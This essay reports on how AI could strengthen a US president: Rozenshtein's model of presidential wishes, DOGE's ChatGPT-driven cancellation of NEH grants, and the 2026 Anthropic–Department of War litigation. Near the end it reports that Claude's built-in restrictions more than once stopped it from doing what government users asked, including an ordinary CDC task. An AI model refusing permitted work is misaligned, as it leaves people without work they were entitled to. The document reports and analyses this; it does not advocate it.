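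Some writers doubt that elections would survive for long if people stopped being useful. They argue that governments listen to citizens because governments need their taxes and work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called the loss of this need *The Intelligence Curse* in a series of essays in 2025. In the 2024 fiscal year, about half of US federal revenue came from personal income tax and another third from payroll taxes, so most of it depended on people having jobs. Taxes on company profits brought in about a tenth.

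Pensioners don't fit this argument well. They do little paid work and take far more from the federal budget than they put in, yet politicians are afraid to anger them because they vote. Where elections work, a government needs votes whether or not it needs workers. The argument better explains why rulers first granted the vote, often when they wanted money or soldiers, and why a ruler who could take it away might decide not to.

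Davidson and his co-authors compared a government living on AI revenue to an oil state, and research on oil offers a partial test. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic than their income and other characteristics would predict. He found evidence that oil governments use low taxes and generous spending to reduce the demand for representation, and that they spend more on repression. He also found signs that oil wealth does less than other wealth to move people into the kinds of work and education associated with democracy.

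Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), that oil countries may differ from others for reasons that predate the oil. A weak state with few industries will depend on oil when it finds some, and might have been a dictatorship anyway. They followed countries over many decades, some back to the nineteenth century, and tested whether each became less democratic as it came to rely on oil, compared with similar countries that did not. They usually found no such decline, and in some tests oil was associated with more democracy.

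Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hold back democracy after about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies ran most of the industry and kept much of the profit. Then governments nationalised it, and the money went to the rulers. This explanation plausibly reconciles the two results, but it does not settle the argument, because much else changed around 1980.

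If they are right, the political effect of AI profits depends on who collects them. Profits that stay with the companies and their shareholders enrich people who may or may not support the government. If the money went straight to the treasury, through a nationalised laboratory or a large public stake, it would be more like Saudi oil revenue. The five per cent stakes under discussion in 2026 would give the treasury far too small a share to be comparable.

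The evidence linking oil revenue to authoritarian rule is mostly about dictatorships that lasted, with much less about democracies that fell. Norway was a secure democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and remains one. Alaska has relied largely on oil revenue for decades, abolished its income tax in 1980 and still votes governors out of office. In a rich country with working elections, AI revenue alone would probably threaten democracy slowly, if at all.

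The comparison with oil understates the risk from AI. An oil state sells its oil abroad but still has to spend the money on people, because it needs them to patrol streets and read intercepted emails. Gulf monarchies also employ a large share of their citizens, partly to keep them content. A government with advanced AI could get both its revenue and its policing from the same data centres. However, if most of an AI company's customers are households and firms at home, the government still has a reason to want them to have money. It loses that reason only when the customers are abroad or the largest customer is the government itself.

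## Bureaucratic fragmentation and AI in the civil service

A newly elected US president takes charge of nearly three million civilian employees, most of whom already had their jobs. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that his successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, would find this frustrating. Truman said Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and "nothing will happen", unlike in the Army.

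### Why nothing happens

This is partly because no official can see the whole government. Each agency keeps its own records, and privacy law often requires a written agreement before two agencies can match their records. The White House mostly learns what the agencies choose to report.

Orders also pass through many officials. Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's national security division, describes career officials who delay a directive, misread it, quietly resist it or never learn what the president wants.

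Many of these officials belong to professions with their own standards. A government statistician who invented a jobs figure would lose the respect of other statisticians, even if the president approved. Federal law also forbids agencies to punish employees for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. An employee punished for refusing can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such cases, and can often appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The law doesn't protect employees who refuse an order because they think it is unwise, if the order is lawful.

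Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, can demand documents and report what they find to Congress. Agencies also obstruct each other, even when the president's allies run them. In February 2025, the cost-cutting drive that Elon Musk was leading for President Trump sent federal employees a mass email asking them to list what they had done that week. The FBI, the State Department and the Pentagon at first told their staff not to answer, although Trump had chosen the heads of all three.

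This friction is a crude check. It delays disability payments as well as illegal orders, and a president elected on a promise of change has good reason to resent it.

### A model of the president

In his October 2025 lecture, Rozenshtein named five ways AI could strengthen a president. Four extend what a president can do: permanent emergencies, complete enforcement of the law, mass government messaging, and national security systems that outsiders can't examine. The fifth would let the president control how officials at every level use those powers.

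The unitary executive doctrine already gives the president a claim to that control, but no president has had the time to exercise it. Rozenshtein estimates that even a hard-working president can form opinions on only 20 or 30 major issues and must leave everything else to officials. He warns that a model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, which he calls "TrumpGPT", could overcome this limit.

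Agencies would route memos and recommendations through the model, which would compare them with what the president would probably want. It could also produce a presidential opinion on matters the president has never considered, such as organic food labels. To keep the model from drifting from the president's views, a White House aide would regularly ask the president about a sample of recent decisions and feed the answers back. In a further step, the model would make routine decisions itself. Rozenshtein thinks none of this requires AGI.

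### One permit, decided twice

Wetlands are one of the subjects Rozenshtein mentions. Suppose a company wants to fill four acres of marsh to build a gas plant.

Today, an engineer in a district office of the Army Corps of Engineers publishes a company's application to build on a marsh and asks other agencies for comments. A biologist at the Environmental Protection Agency objects that the marsh protects a nearby town from floods. The engineer asks the company whether it could build on drier land. After eight months of argument, the Corps allows the company to fill one acre, and the president never hears about the case.

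Suppose both officials must clear their drafts with the president's model. The president has talked about gas hundreds of times but has never mentioned this marsh. The model marks the biologist's objection as inconsistent with the president's energy policy, and she drops it rather than explain herself to a political appointee. The engineer never reads about the floods, and the company gets its four acres in three weeks. No one has disobeyed or lost a job, and officially, two agencies have reached their own conclusions.

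The Corps would still have to follow the Clean Water Act, whose rules generally forbid filling a marsh if the company has a practical and less harmful alternative. A neighbour whose property flooded could sue, and would have a stronger case if the Corps had poorly documented its reasons for granting the permit. But the same AI could write a thorough justification for the engineer to sign.

The president's feedback would be a weak control. If the president reviewed 20 decisions a month and the model got 14 per cent of all decisions wrong, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that all 20 looked fine. After a year without a complaint, the aide could be fairly confident that the error rate was below about 1.3 per cent, but only if the president's views had stayed the same. Still, presidents now review almost no decisions of this kind, so even weak feedback would give them more control than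 they have.

### Goldsmith's objections

Jack Goldsmith questioned Rozenshtein about this in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025, using a recent military operation as a test. That September, American forces had twice attacked a boat that the government said was smuggling drugs. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith doubted that a model trained on Trump's statements would have predicted this.

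Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have approved the strike, but conceded that Trump has unstable preferences and may have none on some questions. He thought the model would matter least in such prominent cases, where senior aides already work hard to guess what the president wants, and more in remote offices that no appointee watches.

But presidents have said least about the decisions those offices make. On an obscure question, the model would have to extrapolate from a few loosely related remarks, and its answer would depend heavily on its training. Much of the new power might therefore go to the aides and engineers who adjust the model rather than to the president.

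Goldsmith also pointed out that officials learn things by arguing with each other. Agencies bring up facts the president didn't know, like the flood risk in the marsh. Rozenshtein replied that nobody should assume AI can't do the same. That may be right, since a capable model could find the flood maps. But a model that used them to argue against the president's wishes would be doing the biologist's job instead of removing her objections.

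A sensible president might also prefer a model trained on the judgment of an expert defence secretary, who might prefer one trained on the judgment of someone lower down. Rozenshtein agreed, but thought that several models at different levels would still increase the president's control. Goldsmith also questioned whether the government was competent to build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein accepted that it could not do so everywhere, but he thought some tasks would be easy to automate. For example, a model could score every asylum application, and a president could set it to refuse everyone or accept nearly everyone.

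Under this questioning, Rozenshtein settled for a smaller claim, that a model only has to follow the president's wishes more closely than present officials do, at a tolerable cost, even if it copies the president imperfectly. For lawyers who study the presidency, he said, even "a 10 percent more powerful executive" would be a very big deal. The figure is only an illustration, since there is no unit for measuring presidential power. But the smaller claim is much easier to defend than the lecture's picture of an executive too powerful to restrain, and Goldsmith found it much more plausible.

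Goldsmith also asked why this would be bad, since voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein answered that people should imagine a president from the other party with the same tool.

### Information going up

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, disagrees with Rozenshtein and expects a larger gain in power from sending information up to one model in the Oval Office than from sending the president's preferences down.

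In DiNapoli's design, the president talks to a central system connected to several AI agents, each with its own classified and unclassified data. One agent might cover the State Department and another the Treasury, or they might be divided by function, with one for briefings and another for legal analysis. Keeping their data separate would prevent a fact invented by one agent from spreading to the others. DiNapoli imagines President Kennedy consulting such a system during the Cuban missile crisis, after hearing from his human advisers.

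The law would restrain this model less than it restrains other government AI, because most current restrictions come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president need not follow. The Fourth Amendment would still limit surveillance of Americans, and the Presidential Records Act would probably cover some of the model's inputs and outputs. Congress could also make the model's funding conditional on full logging. DiNapoli asks whether a president who simply did what the model advised would be giving up duties that the Constitution assigns to the president personally, a question no court has answered.

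A model like this would solve only part of the problem Truman described. Truman thought Eisenhower would struggle to get people to act, and even a president who knew everything would still need them to act. Knowledge would help indirectly, because a president who can see which office is delaying an order can replace the person in charge, which makes orders harder to resist.

### Reasons an official has to say no

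O'Keefe and two fellow lawyers argue that the country would lose several safeguards against unlawful orders if AI agents took over officials' work. Officials have reasons to refuse such orders. The law protects them if they do, a later president's prosecutors may charge them if they don't, and they have moral and political commitments of their own. AI agents have none of these incentives by default, and the lawyers expect the government to build them to obey unless the law requires otherwise. They also expect fewer leaks and less time for courts to intervene.

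They also list the loss of attribution, meaning the ability to tell whether the government was behind an action. People can usually establish whether a man with a badge is a federal officer, but if an AI agent hacked a rival politician's email, investigators might never be able to connect the hack to the government.

All this assumes that, at present, officials resist and the public can find out who did what. A case from 2025 tests both assumptions, because people made the same kind of decision first without AI and then with it.

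### One prompt and 1,400 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities pays for books, archives and research. Outside experts normally review each application, staff make a recommendation, and a council of 26 private citizens advises the chair, who decides. Chairs follow the council more than 90 per cent of the time. An official with about two decades at the agency could remember only a couple of cancelled grants, and in those cases the recipient had broken the terms.

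McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how the endowment responded in the spring of 2025 to Trump's order that agencies stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Its staff rated active grants by how closely they related to such subjects. Then two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the White House unit behind the cost-cutting drive. Neither had worked in government or reviewed a humanities project before.

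Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. He gave ChatGPT more than 1,100 short grant descriptions from a spreadsheet, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and an instruction to begin the answer with yes or no, but he did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes and for a plan to digitise old books that have movable flaps.

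The acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated reasons for termination made no sense, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff wrote the termination notices, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from outside the agency's email system. The notices ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, and about 40 survived.

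ChatGPT played a small part in this. One person could have read 1,100 descriptions in about a week, at two minutes each. DOGE had also searched for words such as "gay" and "tribal", which doesn't require AI. ChatGPT's contribution was to quickly produce reasons that looked like the result of a review, for grants that the staff had found no reason to cancel.

The human checks failed for other reasons. McDonald objected and then gave way, although the law gave the chair, not DOGE, authority over the grants. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved fast to stop employees "dragging their feet". Fox had told McDonald of pressure "from the top", which Cavanaugh admitted under oath was untrue. So a presidential aide can invoke the president's name without the president's knowledge, and a reliable model of the president's wishes might reduce that problem.

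The case also bears on attribution. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. The judge ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more, including the spreadsheet with ChatGPT's answers. Those answers were strong evidence because each recorded an absurd reason next to the name of the grant. If two people had worked from private hunches instead, they would have left much less evidence.

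The court ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. It ordered the government to withdraw the notices, according to LCW's *Court strikes down grant terminations driven by DOGE review process*. The government could not blame ChatGPT, which the judge called the government's "chosen instrument", as quoted in Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*. But the ruling came 13 months after the notices, and some scholars had taken unpaid leave to write their books.

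### Merging the records

DOGE's work on data threatened the separation between agencies more directly. In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos" and give officials he designated full access to unclassified records. That month a judge blocked DOGE from seeing personal data at the Social Security Administration, but the Supreme Court lifted the block in June.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, found in *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) that one DOGE employee had access to three of the systems the Treasury uses to pay the government's bills. The employee could copy data from all three and briefly had permission, granted by mistake, to change or delete data in one. GAO found no sign of any changes. According to MeriTalk's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems Created IT Security Risks*,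 a DOGE employee also sent unencrypted payment information to a DOGE team at another agency without approval.

A second audit, GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026), found that the DOGE staff assigned to that agency between 16 April and 25 July 2025 did not access its IT systems. However, Daniel Berulis, a whistleblower at the agency, had alleged that DOGE staff got into its systems in March, before the period the audit covers.

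In August 2025, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged in a separate complaint that DOGE staff had copied a database of more than 300 million Americans' records to an insecure cloud system. Like Mark Klein at AT&T, Borges and Berulis knew enough to object because their jobs let them see the systems.

None of this copying required AI, because people handed over passwords when others with the president's backing asked for them. AI makes the merged records more useful, since it can search them for patterns that clerks would not have time to look for. It is uncertain how far DOGE got with such uses. Rozenshtein said in his lecture that DOGE had used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to sort employees' replies to a mass email. Six weeks later he told Goldsmith that he was relying on press reports about Llama 2 and did not know how far DOGE had got.

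### Dismissals and a Supreme Court ruling

Other changes since January 2025 weakened fragmentation without AI. Four days after taking office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the inspectors general, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

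In February 2025 Trump also dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel and a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, the two bodies that protect employees who refuse illegal orders. Employees can still lawfully refuse such orders, but they have less reason to count on help if they do.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is harder for a president to control because it belongs to Congress, but it relies on agencies for documents. The Daily Herald reported that the White House budget office has stonewalled GAO requests it considered "invasive".

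Then, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had made partly independent by allowing presidents to remove its members only for good cause. The justices ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional, and overruled a 1935 precedent supporting it. The majority reasoned that all executive power belongs to the president, so the president must be able to remove those who exercise it.

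Dozens of other commissions have similar protections, which now look unlikely to survive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court left some questions open, including whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint. The ruling may also threaten the job security of ordinary civil servants. The Federal Reserve kept its protection. In a separate decision that day, the court ruled against Trump's dismissal of a Fed governor on the narrow ground that she had no chance to argue her case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

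Congress could respond by taking powers back from the commissions or by requiring some votes from the minority party before a commission can act. But a president could veto either change.

After *Slaughter*, a president can dismiss a Federal Trade Commissioner who disobeys, but still has to find out what more than a thousand people at the commission are doing. On the day the justices heard the case, Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that he expected the president to win, but thought that even a president who could dismiss every agency head would have limited control over the staff below them. AI could strengthen a president further by supervising those staff.

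### Fewer employees

The federal civilian workforce, excluding the postal service, shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025, to about 2.1 million. Many employees accepted an offer to resign but stay on the payroll for several months. Newhouse (2026) reports an estimate that agencies later replaced 20,600 of them. The government's personnel office disputed the analysis, but said it showed that agencies had left about 85 per cent of the posts empty. Together, those figures imply that nearly 140,000 people took the offer.

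Cuts on this scale have mixed effects on a president's power. They leave fewer people who might refuse an order, and those who remain may be more afraid to refuse. But they also leave fewer people to carry out the president's programme. In Minnesota, for example, the government had too few lawyers for its immigration cases. Until now, a president who emptied an agency also lost the use of it, but AI could change that by doing the work of the people who left.

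### How far adoption has got

So far the government's use of AI is broad but mostly shallow. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the official count of 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports growth of 69 per cent, from a higher 2024 figure. Clearer reporting instructions probably explain some of the increase, and a few agencies listed ordinary statistics software as AI.

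Nearly 60 per cent of the projects whose stage is known were still trials or had not started, according to Brookings. Agencies' own staff were building about half of the projects not yet deployed. They had built 28 per cent of the deployed projects, and contractors had worked on the rest. This may be because agencies can build a prototype but struggle to turn it into something that thousands of people can use.

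O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that the government adopts software slowly and clumsily, and expect this to continue for some time. Agencies start planning their budgets a year and a half before the money arrives, by which time the AI they asked for is out of date. A major change to a system can require a new security review, and collecting feedback from the public may need approval that takes six to nine months. Between January 2025 and the spring of 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI skills. Some of its computer systems are also very old, including the tax agency's main file of individual taxpayers, which dates from the 1960s.

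These obstacles would delay anything as ambitious as Rozenshtein's model of the president, but they did not stop Fox, who needed only ChatGPT and a spreadsheet. The official inventory also leaves out the Pentagon, parts of the intelligence community and any AI use by DOGE, so its coverage is weakest for the uses most relevant to a state AGI project.

The rules for risky uses also have a gap, because they require agencies to take extra precautions only when AI is the "principal basis" for an important decision. A model that only advises officials, like the one in the marsh example, might not be covered, even if nobody ever dared to disagree with it. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact systems already in use also lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks.

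Adoption has sped up since that inventory. By September 2026, more than 70 per cent of staff at the personnel office were using language models, according to Jamison (2026) in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*. That month, Konkel (2026) reported in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that the agency, which supplies the armed forces, had nearly 200 AI agents working autonomously. These are office and supply tasks, very different from having a model speak for the president.

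Hiring is closer to Rozenshtein's worry. In August the personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't need the extra precautions, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). In 2025 the office told agencies to ask many applicants how they would advance the president's policies. AI could score thousands of those answers for enthusiasm, though there is no evidence that any agency has tried it.

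The cuts are now also affecting how agencies supervise AI. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department said the cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks what the AI does. The employees had left first, rather than losing their jobs to AI, and the department no longer had enough people to check the software's work.

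## The Anthropic dispute with the US Department of War

A government that replaces its staff with AI still depends on whoever supplies the AI. In 2026 the US government bought its most capable models from a handful of companies, any of which could attach conditions or refuse to sell. In February one of them, Anthropic, refused to allow two uses of its model Claude, and the administration tried to exclude the company from all federal business. The lawsuits that followed are the best test so far of whether a supplier's refusal can restrain a government.

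### Two exceptions to "any lawful use"

Most of the facts below come from *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The two sides disputed few of these facts.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

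In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, made this a general policy by telling officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons, an objection that better models might remove. On surveillance, the company argued instead that AI had changed what a government could do to Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Better models would make that problem worse. A contract that permits every lawful use leaves the limits to the law, and people who suspect secret surveillance have great trouble getting a court to hear them.

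The department argued that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company with such a veto could block a lawful operation that most voters supported. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, which backs the administration, made a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argued that the armed forces cannot plan properly if a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

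### The ultimatum

The American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made the negotiations worse. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the operation, and officials took this as a sign that Anthropic might one day interfere. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to what it had done.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implied that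 Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implied that the government could not do without it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose that ban.

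The bureaucracy hardly slowed the president's ban. The government's central purchasing agency and its personnel office both suspended Claude that same Friday. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". None of these agencies had been part of the dispute. One administrator can block a piece of software in a few minutes, so a reluctant official has very little opportunity to delay an order like this.

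The department prepared the formal paperwork after Hegseth's announcement. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation. Instead, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

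### Two statutes and two courts

The department sent Anthropic two designation letters, each based on a different statute, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Section 3252 of title 10 applies to national security systems at the defence department. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to purchasing across the government. A company can challenge the first designation in a federal trial court, but it has to challenge the second directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed a challenge in each court on 9 March.

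| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by 2 to 1 |
| What the court reviewed | Both social media orders and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "subvert" a system | Sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
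| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |

### The California ruling

Judge Lin blocked the bans and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. In August she made the order permanent and denied the government a seven-day pause.

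For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for the penalties. The government could still win by proving it would have imposed them anyway. Lin found unusually direct evidence of motive. Hegseth had complained in his post of Anthropic's "arrogance", and Michael had written in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. But Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years, and nobody had recorded a security concern until the argument became public.

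Lin held that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector explained in written declarations that the company could not reach, change or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and the government stopped making the claim. A meeting before the designation could have cleared this up.

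Lin also held that section 3252 did not apply. Congress wrote it to stop adversaries from secretly sabotaging military systems, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. The statute also requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to the committees contained no such explanation.

Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment for what it had said, but did not give it a right to restrict what the military does. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering the ban, and left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

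### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. In an order quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during an armed conflict.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it; Trump appointed both. The ruling depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something,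 with no bad motive required. The definition, in words quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On that reading, Anthropic could be a supply chain risk even if its intentions were good, because it controls how Claude behaves and can make it decline tasks.

The majority also had a better technical argument than the one in Michael's memo. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but the judges answered that the company trains each new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A supplier that can't interfere with the installed model still decides how the next one will behave, and the department would fall behind if it never upgraded. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges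 also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security users, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That worry is reasonable in a supplier relationship, but it would more easily justify changing suppliers than calling one a security threat.

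On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation. On notice, the judges accepted that urgency allowed the department to act first and hear Anthropic afterwards. They thought earlier notice would have changed nothing, because the department had sent its supporting documents on 19 March and rejected Anthropic's objections on 3 June. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which seems at odds with its claim of urgency, though a large organisation may need that long to replace software it depends on.

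Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so cover only deliberate subversion by deception. An openly stated contract term involves no deception. She added that, on the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

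Henderson's reading seems closer to what Congress intended. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. But the majority was right that the 2018 law is broader than section 3252, since Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

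The rulings therefore conflict less than they seem to. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. But the two courts also disagreed about why the same officials acted as they did in the same week, and that conflict is harder to explain. Lin was also judging the two furious posts, which the D.C. Circuit did not have to review, but she found the same complaint about the press in the memo behind the designations.

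### Whether the designation still stood

After Lin's August ruling, a department official said that the designation still stood. Lin had just set aside the section 3252 designation, but the one under the 2018 law, which she had no power to review, remained in force. The official's statement was consistent with her order if it referred only to that one, but anyone who did not know there were two designations would have thought the department was ignoring a judge.

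The surviving designation keeps Claude out of the department's own systems and stops contractors from using it on defence contracts. Lin's order lets other agencies use Claude and lets defence contractors buy it for unrelated work. The department would have been disobeying that order if it had relied on the surviving designation to enforce the wider bans, but the record suggests that the government complied. After the March injunction, the administration removed the labels covered by Lin's order and cleared the way for government employees to use Claude again, according to a court filing described in AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In August, Lin wrote that the government had been complying with that injunction for more than five months.

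The government obeyed the court and still excluded Anthropic from military work. It had used two statutes, and it needed to win under only one of them to bar Anthropic from the department's own purchases.

The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it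 would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case record last updated in mid-November, lists no settlement.

The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked the appeals court in California to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule. Congress could end the argument about "manipulate" by adding the word "adversary" to the 2018 law, although the president could veto the change.

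### Limits that existed only on paper

Lin's finding that Anthropic's limits on the department were "purely contractual" matters more for a state AGI project than the result of either case. The company could not enforce the limits technically, and it could not read the department's prompts or otherwise directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov's monitoring system scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

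If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to track thousands of Americans through their phone location records, the contract would have forbidden it, but Anthropic would not have known. The limit would have worked only if the model had been trained to decline, or if somebody in the department had read the contract and objected. An official's refusal is a familiar check, but here the official could also have cited the contract.

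The department fought hard to remove that document, so it must have had some value. Government lawyers take contracts seriously, and a broken promise to a supplier can end up in court. Officials may also have feared that Anthropic would train the same limits into a later model, where they would be much harder to ignore.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could matter most for training. If a supplier is a supply chain risk whenever it can make its product decline tasks, that definition could also cover a company that sells law-following AI. The department asks only for lawful uses, so in principle it has no reason to object to a model that refuses illegal ones. But when the supplier and the department disagree about what is legal, the secretary could exclude the supplier first and hear its arguments later.

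### The price of refusing

The case gives some support to the view that existing checks work. Anthropic, which the president had attacked by name, got an injunction in 17 days, and the administration obeyed it. The judge made officials produce their reasons, and their most alarming claim did not hold up. Reporters used unnamed insiders to cover the negotiations in January and February, so the public knew what the dispute was about before the deadline. Retired military officers, civil liberties groups and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company. Rozenshtein also filed one.

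But Anthropic was an exceptionally strong plaintiff. It had a letter stating what the government had done to it, the money to fight in two courts, and a business that survived while it waited. The bans still worried more than a hundred of its corporate customers, and Anthropic estimated that the bans could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Trade associations told Lin that other contractors feared the same treatment. A smaller company that saw this might well accept the "any lawful use" term without telling the press, and the matter would never reach a court.

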